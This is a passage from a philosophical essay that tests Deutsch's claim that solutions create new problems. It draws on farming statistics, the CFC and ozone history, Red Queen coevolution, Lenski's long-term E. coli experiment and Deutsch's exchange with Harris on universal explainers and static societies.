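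One of his numerical examples is modern farming. Between 1951 and 1966, world food production rose by 34 percent, while yearly spending on tractors rose by 63 percent, on nitrate fertilizer by 146 percent and on pesticides by 300 percent. Each unit of food therefore took 1.8 times as much spending on fertilizer as before and three times as much on pesticides. World population grew by almost a third over the same period, so nearly all this extra spending went into keeping food per person about where it was.

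These figures leave out the labour and land that farmers saved by using tractors and chemicals. The real price of grain fell over the second half of the century, which would not have happened if a tonne of grain took more effort overall. The return on one input can fall while the return on all of them together rises. Tainter accepts that a new source of energy or a major invention can postpone the decline, but he thinks the returns on these will also fall in time.

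Even if solutions become more expensive, the problems that follow them need not be larger. The cost of replacing refrigerants has been modest. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million over the next three years for the fund that helps poorer countries replace these gases. Companies and customers pay much more, but there is no sign that the effort is exhausting anyone's resources.

### The optimists' reply

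Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker accept that problems will keep arising. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker says he often cites Deutsch's motto that problems are inevitable and solvable, and that solutions create new problems to solve. They reply to pessimists that people prefer the new problems to the old ones, and that only more knowledge can solve them.

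Pinker's evidence is mainly long-term trends. About four in ten children born in 1800 died before age five, compared with fewer than four in a hundred now. Child mortality is a better test than any single chain of problems, because it includes the deaths that solutions cause as well as those they prevent. If pollution and resistant bacteria had killed as many children as vaccines and clean water saved, the rate would not have fallen. But it leaves out harm that has not happened yet, such as most of the damage from global warming, and harm to animals.

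Deutsch argues for pursuing knowledge because nobody can tell in advance which knowledge a problem will need. In the dialogue, he tells Pinker that someone in 1900 who wanted to know how to generate enough electricity for 2000 would never have thought of studying uranium. The discovery of the threat to ozone similarly depended on a detector that Lovelock had built for other purposes and on two chemists who were curious about where CFCs end up. A society that had stopped doing research in 1930 would have gone on releasing CFCs without knowing why skin cancer was increasing.

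Knowledge was not enough, though. DuPont and the governments knew about the danger for over a decade before they acted, and what reduced the harm was an agreement to stop. Deutsch can say that knowing how to reach such an agreement is also knowledge, but if every remedy counts as knowledge, the claim that only knowledge solves problems gives little help in choosing a remedy.

### What would show that the optimists are wrong

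The claim that people would rather have the new problems is testable only if it comes with a time limit, because otherwise optimists can answer any bad result by waiting for the next solution. In 1980 the claim looked false, since anyone who understood the ozone layer would have preferred leaky ammonia pumps to CFCs. By 2020 the chain of solutions as a whole looked like an improvement.

A fair test would be to ask people who understand life before and after an advance whether they would go back, and to do this for many advances, each after a fixed period such as fifty years. Another would be to look for a long fall in life expectancy caused by earlier solutions. Life expectancy did fall slightly in the United States between 2014 and 2017, partly because of overdoses in an epidemic that began with prescription painkillers. A similar fall across the world, lasting a generation, would be strong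 evidence against Pinker's view.

Whether the new problem is smaller also depends on whom we ask. Hart and colleagues conclude that the long-lived replacements for CFCs account for virtually all of the rise in TFA in Arctic ice, far from most of the people who enjoy the air conditioning. Those people may prefer the new problem to the old one, while people who get only the pollution may not. We can't ask future generations, who will live with whatever effects TFA has.

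A permanent harm does not automatically outweigh everything else. If TFA turned out to cause a few illnesses a year indefinitely, people might still reasonably prefer it to the warming it replaced. But a side effect that ended civilization could outweigh any number of good chains, because it would end the benefits of every earlier advance and prevent all later ones.

The refrigerant chain may have come close to something much worse. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if manufacturers had used bromine instead of the chemically similar chlorine, there would have been a severe ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it. Bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine. In 2014 estimates, Halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas with one bromine atom, has an ozone-depletion value of about 15, compared with 0.73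 for CFC-12, which has two chlorine atoms. Industry chose chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone, so it was partly luck that the damage wasn't worse.

A good record so far is weak evidence about such risks. Suppose each major advance has a one in a thousand chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster. The chance of getting through a hundred advances safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, so a hundred successes are almost as likely as they would be if there were no risk. The chance of getting through a thousand is only about 37 percent. And since no one would be left to record such a disaster, any record we can examine will be free of one.

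Deutsch answers that stopping is not safe either, since a society without new knowledge will eventually meet a plague or an asteroid it cannot handle. This is true in the long run, but natural dangers seem to be rare. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019, from how long humans have already survived, that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below one in 87,000, or about 1 percent over a thousand years. Stopping would therefore be fairly safe for a long time if natural disasters were the only danger. But people who stopped now would still have their nuclear weapons and the greenhouse gases already in the air, and would lose the chance of finding better ways to deal with them.

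Even before people understand an advance, they can choose whether to spread it widely. Nobody in 1930 could have predicted the ozone hole, but a chemist could have noticed that nothing seemed to destroy CFC-12 and asked where it would go. A rule against releasing large amounts of any substance that lasts for many decades would have stopped both CFCs and TFA before anyone knew what harm they might do. It would also have blocked some harmless and useful products, and done nothing about sulphur dioxide, which breaks down within days.

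## Whether the pattern needs human beings

The problems that followed CFCs arose because people made the gases, sold them and later objected to their effects. If the pattern comes only from human minds and institutions, it should be missing from the more than three billion years of evolution before people existed.

### Popper's amoeba

Popper thought the pattern occurs in all living things. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he treated the organs and behaviour of animals and plants as counterparts of theories, tentative solutions to problems that lead to new problems. On this view an eye is a tentative solution to the problem of finding food and avoiding enemies, and natural selection corrects errors by killing animals whose eyes serve them badly. Futility Closet's *In a Nutshell* (2020) quotes his remark that "the amoeba dislikes erring while Einstein is intrigued by it". Einstein looked for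 mistakes in his theories and could give up a theory without dying.

Biology contains solutions that led to new problems. A bacterium that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants, but a cell that does the same inside an animal may start a tumour, so cancer is a side effect of living as a many-celled animal. Animals have since evolved defences such as the gene p53, which stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them die. In 2002 Stuart Tyner and colleagues described mice with an overactive form of p53. These mice had fewer tumours than ordinary mice but aged early, so the defence against cancer also seemed to create a new problem. In the same year, though, Isabel García-Cao and colleagues gave mice an extra copy of the gene with its normal controls, and these mice resisted tumours and aged normally.

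The immune system has a similar history. Vertebrates make some of their immune receptors by shuffling pieces of genes at random, which lets them recognize germs that none of their ancestors met. Some of the receptors also fit the body's own tissues. The thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, destroys most of the cells that carry them, but the survivors can cause autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes. Regulatory cells restrain many of the survivors, but tumours can attract regulatory cells and so escape attack.

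### The Red Queen

In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a reason why adaptation should create new problems throughout nature. He plotted how long families and genera had lasted in the fossil record. Within a group such as the mammals, old families and genera seemed about as likely to die out in the next million years as young ones, so they had apparently not become better at surviving. He explained this by proposing that species depend on limited resources, so what one gains, others lose. If foxes become faster, hares have a new problem, and if hares then become faster too, the foxes lose their advantage. He called this the Red Queen's hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

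The fossil evidence has become weaker since then. In 2008 Seth Finnegan and colleagues found that, in most periods, older genera of marine animals were less likely to die out than young ones. The mechanism is easier to observe in the laboratory. *Caenorhabditis elegans and Serratia marcescens host-parasite coevolution model strains* (Morran 2026) describes worms and bacterial parasites that biologists have bred for two decades. In a 2011 experiment, worms that could only fertilize themselves soon died out when the parasite evolved alongside them. Populations that could also mate survived, and mating became more common, probably because it produces new combinations of genes that the parasite has not adapted to.

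Rivals can also belong to the same species. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, asks why living things don't multiply ever faster if natural selection keeps making them fitter. Suppose a habitat holds exactly two million individuals, half of an old type and half of a new type that is 70 percent fitter. After one round of competition, there are about 1.26 million of the new type and 0.74 million of the old. Eventually only the new type is left, but the total is still two million, so each individual leaves one descendant on average, as the old type did before the new one appeared.

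Let *W* be the average number of descendants of the old type and *W*′ that of the new type. Let *E* be an environment full of the old type and *E*′ one full of the new. Then

*W*′(*E*′) − *W*(*E*) = [*W*′(*E*) − *W*(*E*)] + [*W*′(*E*′) − *W*′(*E*)]

In the example, the first bracket is 1.7 − 1 = 0.7, which is the new type's advantage while it is rare. The second is 1 − 1.7 = −0.7, because the new type does worse once it has to compete with itself, and this cancels the whole gain.

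Kokko's best illustration is a forest. Each tree grows tall to escape the shade of the others, but the forest as a whole receives no more light than a meadow would, and energy that could have gone into seeds goes into trunks. Shade is a displaced problem by the same test that made infection with a resistant germ an old problem, since the trees are as short of light as their low-growing ancestors were. But a tall tree can blow down in a storm, a problem its ancestors didn't have.

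### Twelve populations in an unchanging world

Van Valen's species have new problems because other species keep changing. A harder test is whether something similar happens when the surroundings stay the same. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain and kept them in conditions as constant as possible. According to *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015), a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture every day into 9.9 millilitres of fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can later thaw. To measure fitness, they grow two types together and divide the growth rate of one by that of the other.

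A biologist twenty years earlier might have expected the populations to reach their best within a few thousand generations, according to the 2019 review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this by fitting two formulas to the first 50,000 generations, where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is time in generations:

*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

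*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

The first formula levels off at a fitness of about 1.7, while the second, a power law, keeps rising, but ever more slowly. In the long run, each tenfold increase in time raises fitness by 24 percent. The power law fitted the data better. When the researchers fitted both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, whereas the first formula's predictions were too low.

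Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. They had to leave out three, because one had evolved to eat something else and the other two no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1 percent. The power law had predicted 3.9 percent and the formula with a ceiling 1.3 percent.

This is strong evidence against a ceiling at 1.7 but not against a higher one. Under the power law, fitness would reach 2 after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, and 3 only after more than eight thousand years. A ceiling at 3 would therefore be very hard to detect. These figures also depend on what "fitness" means. Kokko points out that the evolved bacteria outnumber their ancestors when the two grow together, but produce fewer (though larger) cells when each grows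 alone. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, warn that common ways of measuring fitness can give different results.

A rising curve also doesn't show that improvements create new problems. The ancestor may have had very many faults, which natural selection is still correcting one by one. Genetic changes in the bacteria are better evidence. The liquid has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on it. In 2015 Erik Quandt and colleagues traced the history of an enzyme involved. An earlier mutation had made the enzyme more active, which helped the bacteria grow on acetate, one of their waste products, and helped the first citrate-eaters survive while they were still bad at using citrate. Once their descendants became good at it, the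 same mutation harmed them, and new mutations that reduced the enzyme's activity spread. The bacteria needed these later mutations only because they had become good at eating citrate.

New rivals also appeared inside the flasks. Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced the frozen samples in 2017 and found that separate lineages had lived side by side in several populations. The 2024 paper *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that in some populations the lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while each went on evolving. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes one pair, called L and S after the size of their colonies, that has coexisted for over 14,000 generations. L grows faster on glucose, and S does better on by-products that the bacteria release. A study abstract on EcoliWiki reports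 that L could invade S from earlier or later generations, whereas S could invade only earlier L, so the balance between them depended on repeated adaptation. L's success gave S a rival to keep up with but also a source of food, so an advance can create opportunities as well as problems.

Not every experiment produces such pairs. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions how general stable coexistence is. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports none in several species over about 3,000 generations, though that may have been too short a time, since new lineages took about 16,000 generations on average to appear in Lenski's flasks. In *Ecological diversification in rapidly evolving populations*, Wong and Good (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that newcomers often fail because the established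 type keeps improving while the new one is still rare. The newcomer's advantage shrinks, and it usually dies out unless it quickly acquires further useful mutations.

The LTEE is still running. According to *Return of the coli*, a post on the project's website, the experiment resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025 at 82,000 generations, after 7,000 generations in Texas.

### What a problem could be for a bacterium

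A problem exists only if someone has a reason to answer or change something. A bacterium probably has no problems, because it cannot ask questions and nothing seems to matter to it. But an animal that can suffer can have them. A hare with a tumour, for example, has reason to want the pain to stop, even though it does not know what a tumour is.

Biologists can use a weaker definition, in which a population has a problem when some heritable change would let its members leave more descendants. The citrate-eaters' overactive enzyme was a problem in this sense. By this definition, whether something is a problem depends on the surroundings. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the history of bacteria from Lenski's experiment affected how well antibiotics work on them. Earlier work had found that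 most of the evolved populations were easier to kill with these drugs than their ancestor. That would be a problem for the bacteria in a patient taking penicillin, but it is not one in the experiment's flasks, which contain no antibiotics.

De Loof (2015), a biologist, describes all life as "problem-solving activity" and says that the phrase implies no purpose. Popper's philosophy allows for this too. Popper (1968) opposed what he called "belief philosophers", who are interested only in people's beliefs, because he thought knowledge could exist independently of anyone's mind. Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, objected in 1978 that calling an adaptation a solution suggests that the problem existed before the organism, when organisms partly make the conditions they live in. This objection leaves the pattern intact and may even support it, since organisms that change their conditions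 will soon need to adapt again.

Those who reserve the word "problem" for beings with minds can still accept that improvement often changes conditions in a way that makes further change useful, and that this happens without minds. Side effects therefore don't depend on human beings. But new questions and changed standards seem to need a mind of some kind, because someone has to ask the questions or judge by the standards.

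Even in the thin sense, the flasks don't support the claim that every population must go on improving. One of the nine populations, Ara+1, had the lowest fitness at 40,000 generations and so should have had the most room to improve. Yet it gained only 2.5 percent in the next 20,000, while the others gained between 3.7 and 7.6 percent. Lenski and colleagues suspect that some of its early mutations, though useful, left it with fewer possible improvements.

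### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch argues that new questions can arise without a human mind. He explained why in conversation with the writer Sam Harris, who published the transcript as *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). Explanations consist of information, and he holds that physical objects can process information in only one basic way, the kind of computation Turing described. Given the right program, any universal computer can do whatever any other can, apart from differences in memory and speed. People have extended their own memory and speed for thousands of years, first with writing and now with computers. He concludes that people can, in principle, understand any explanation that another being can. Deutsch calls people universal explainers, and he thinks aliens or artificial minds that create knowledge would be too. He dismisses the opposite view as parochial because it treats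 the limits of our present circumstances as limits on what we can ever know.

Harris suspected that people might understand a superintelligent alien no better than a chicken understands a physicist explaining quantum computers. Deutsch answered that a chicken doesn't have enough memory, but that a chimpanzee probably does and lacks only the knowledge of how to learn language and explanations, which surgery could in principle supply.

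Harris then imagined that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and that the survivors' descendants never exceeded that level. He argued that they would presumably never have discovered that computation is universal, so there must be some level of intelligence below which a mind is shut out of such knowledge. Deutsch rejected the premise, because he thinks IQ depends on knowledge and culture rather than hardware. But he agreed that whole populations can be shut out for a very long time, and said this had happened for most of human existence.

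Universality helps Deutsch less here than it seems. A laptop is a universal computer, but it can't explain anything without a suitable program, and Deutsch's own chimpanzee example shows that a brain can have the capacity without the program. The argument makes it likely that no explanation is permanently beyond minds like ours because of their hardware, but it does not show that every such mind will find the explanation or have enough time to follow it.

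Harris's island example applies the same point to action. Two surgeons know everything about removing an appendix, but their friend falls ill on an island where everything is as soft as cheese. Deutsch admits that perhaps no knowledge could save the patient there. He regards this as an ordinary limit of time and place, not a law that makes such operations impossible everywhere. That distinction does not help the patient, because "problems are soluble" is a claim about what knowledge could achieve, and many people die before anyone achieves it.

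Speed also matters. Harris said that an artificial mind a million times faster than ours would do about 20,000 years of human thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that such minds would diverge from us by one year before they diverged by 20,000, and that people could use the same technology to speed up their own brains. If people couldn't do that, the faster minds' solutions might mainly create new problems for them, as the foxes' speed does for the hares.

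Even if Deutsch is right about computation, every solution raises a new problem only if his separate premise also holds, that every solution contains an error worth correcting. His view of computation does imply that, if the pattern comes from knowledge itself, no mind could escape it by thinking in some superior way. But two beings could face the same open questions and have different problems, because they had different reasons to care. For example, beings who never wanted one another's territory could outlaw war without any dispute over self-defence, since none of them would need it as an excuse to attack.

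### Societies that stop solving problems

Deutsch himself gives the best counterexample to the idea that new problems inevitably keep coming. He tells Harris that for most of our species' history, which he puts at 50,000 to 200,000 years, people suffered and wanted things, but hardly anything improved. Tools changed so slowly that it is hard to distinguish those made 10,000 years apart. He calls such societies static, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that they last by suppressing criticism and creativity. He thinks the European Enlightenment is the only attempt to make criticism a lasting tradition that has not failed.

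This history is too bleak. Archaeologists have found engraved ochre in South Africa that is more than 70,000 years old, and small stone points of a similar age that may have been arrowheads. Truly static societies may have been rare, but the idea is coherent. A society that solves almost no problems will create few new ones by doing so. It will still have old problems, such as hunger and disease, and droughts and invaders will bring others. A static society therefore fits the claim that there will always be problems, but almost none of its problems would come from solutions.

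Comfort might also stop progress. Harris asked Deutsch why we see no sign of older civilizations elsewhere in the galaxy. Deutsch suggested, in what he called "idle speculation", that most societies may settle into stasis. He imagined one a million times richer than ours, where everybody performs the same rituals and nobody really suffers, and said it seemed like hell to him. Harris compared it to living on a low peak without knowing that higher ones exist. Biologists use the same picture for a population that no small mutation can improve.

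Whether such people have a problem depends on whether they have reason to want the higher peak. If a far better life is open to them, they arguably have such a reason, even if they never find out. Unlike the inhabitants of Bostrom's solved world, who ask what to do now that nothing needs their effort, these people no longer ask. Their comfort could also be temporary. Deutsch notes that over tens or hundreds of millions of years a nearby supernova would probably destroy them unless they had machines to prevent it, and he thinks we would notice such machines. But a civilization could be comfortable for ten million years before that happened, far longer than our species has existed.

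### A conditional claim

These cases rule out the strongest universal claim, that every being that can solve problems must keep getting new ones from its solutions. A static society solves hardly any problems, and a population can stop improving. It might still be true everywhere that if someone keeps improving, they will continue to meet problems.

Part of this is true by definition. If progress means solving problems, anyone who makes progress forever must always have another problem to solve. But an earlier solution need not have created that problem. It could have existed from the beginning, or come from outside, as a supernova would.

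Continued improvement itself creates some of the later problems, mainly because a solution changes the conditions in which it worked. The citrate-eating bacteria had to adjust an enzyme that had once helped them, and trees that outgrew their neighbours became easier for storms to knock down. Neither case required human standards or institutions. People add another source of problems because they can ask questions about their own solutions, and any other being that creates knowledge could presumably do the same.

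This version is still a generalization rather than a law. A particular advance, such as the end of foot-binding, may create no new problems, and the pattern doesn't apply to a closed subject, where improvement ends because nothing is left to improve. Outside such subjects, there is reason to expect it to hold for any solver, either because its rivals respond to what it does or because it doesn't yet know all the consequences of its own solutions. Neither reason would apply to a solver with no rivals and complete knowledge, but such a solver would have very little left to improve.
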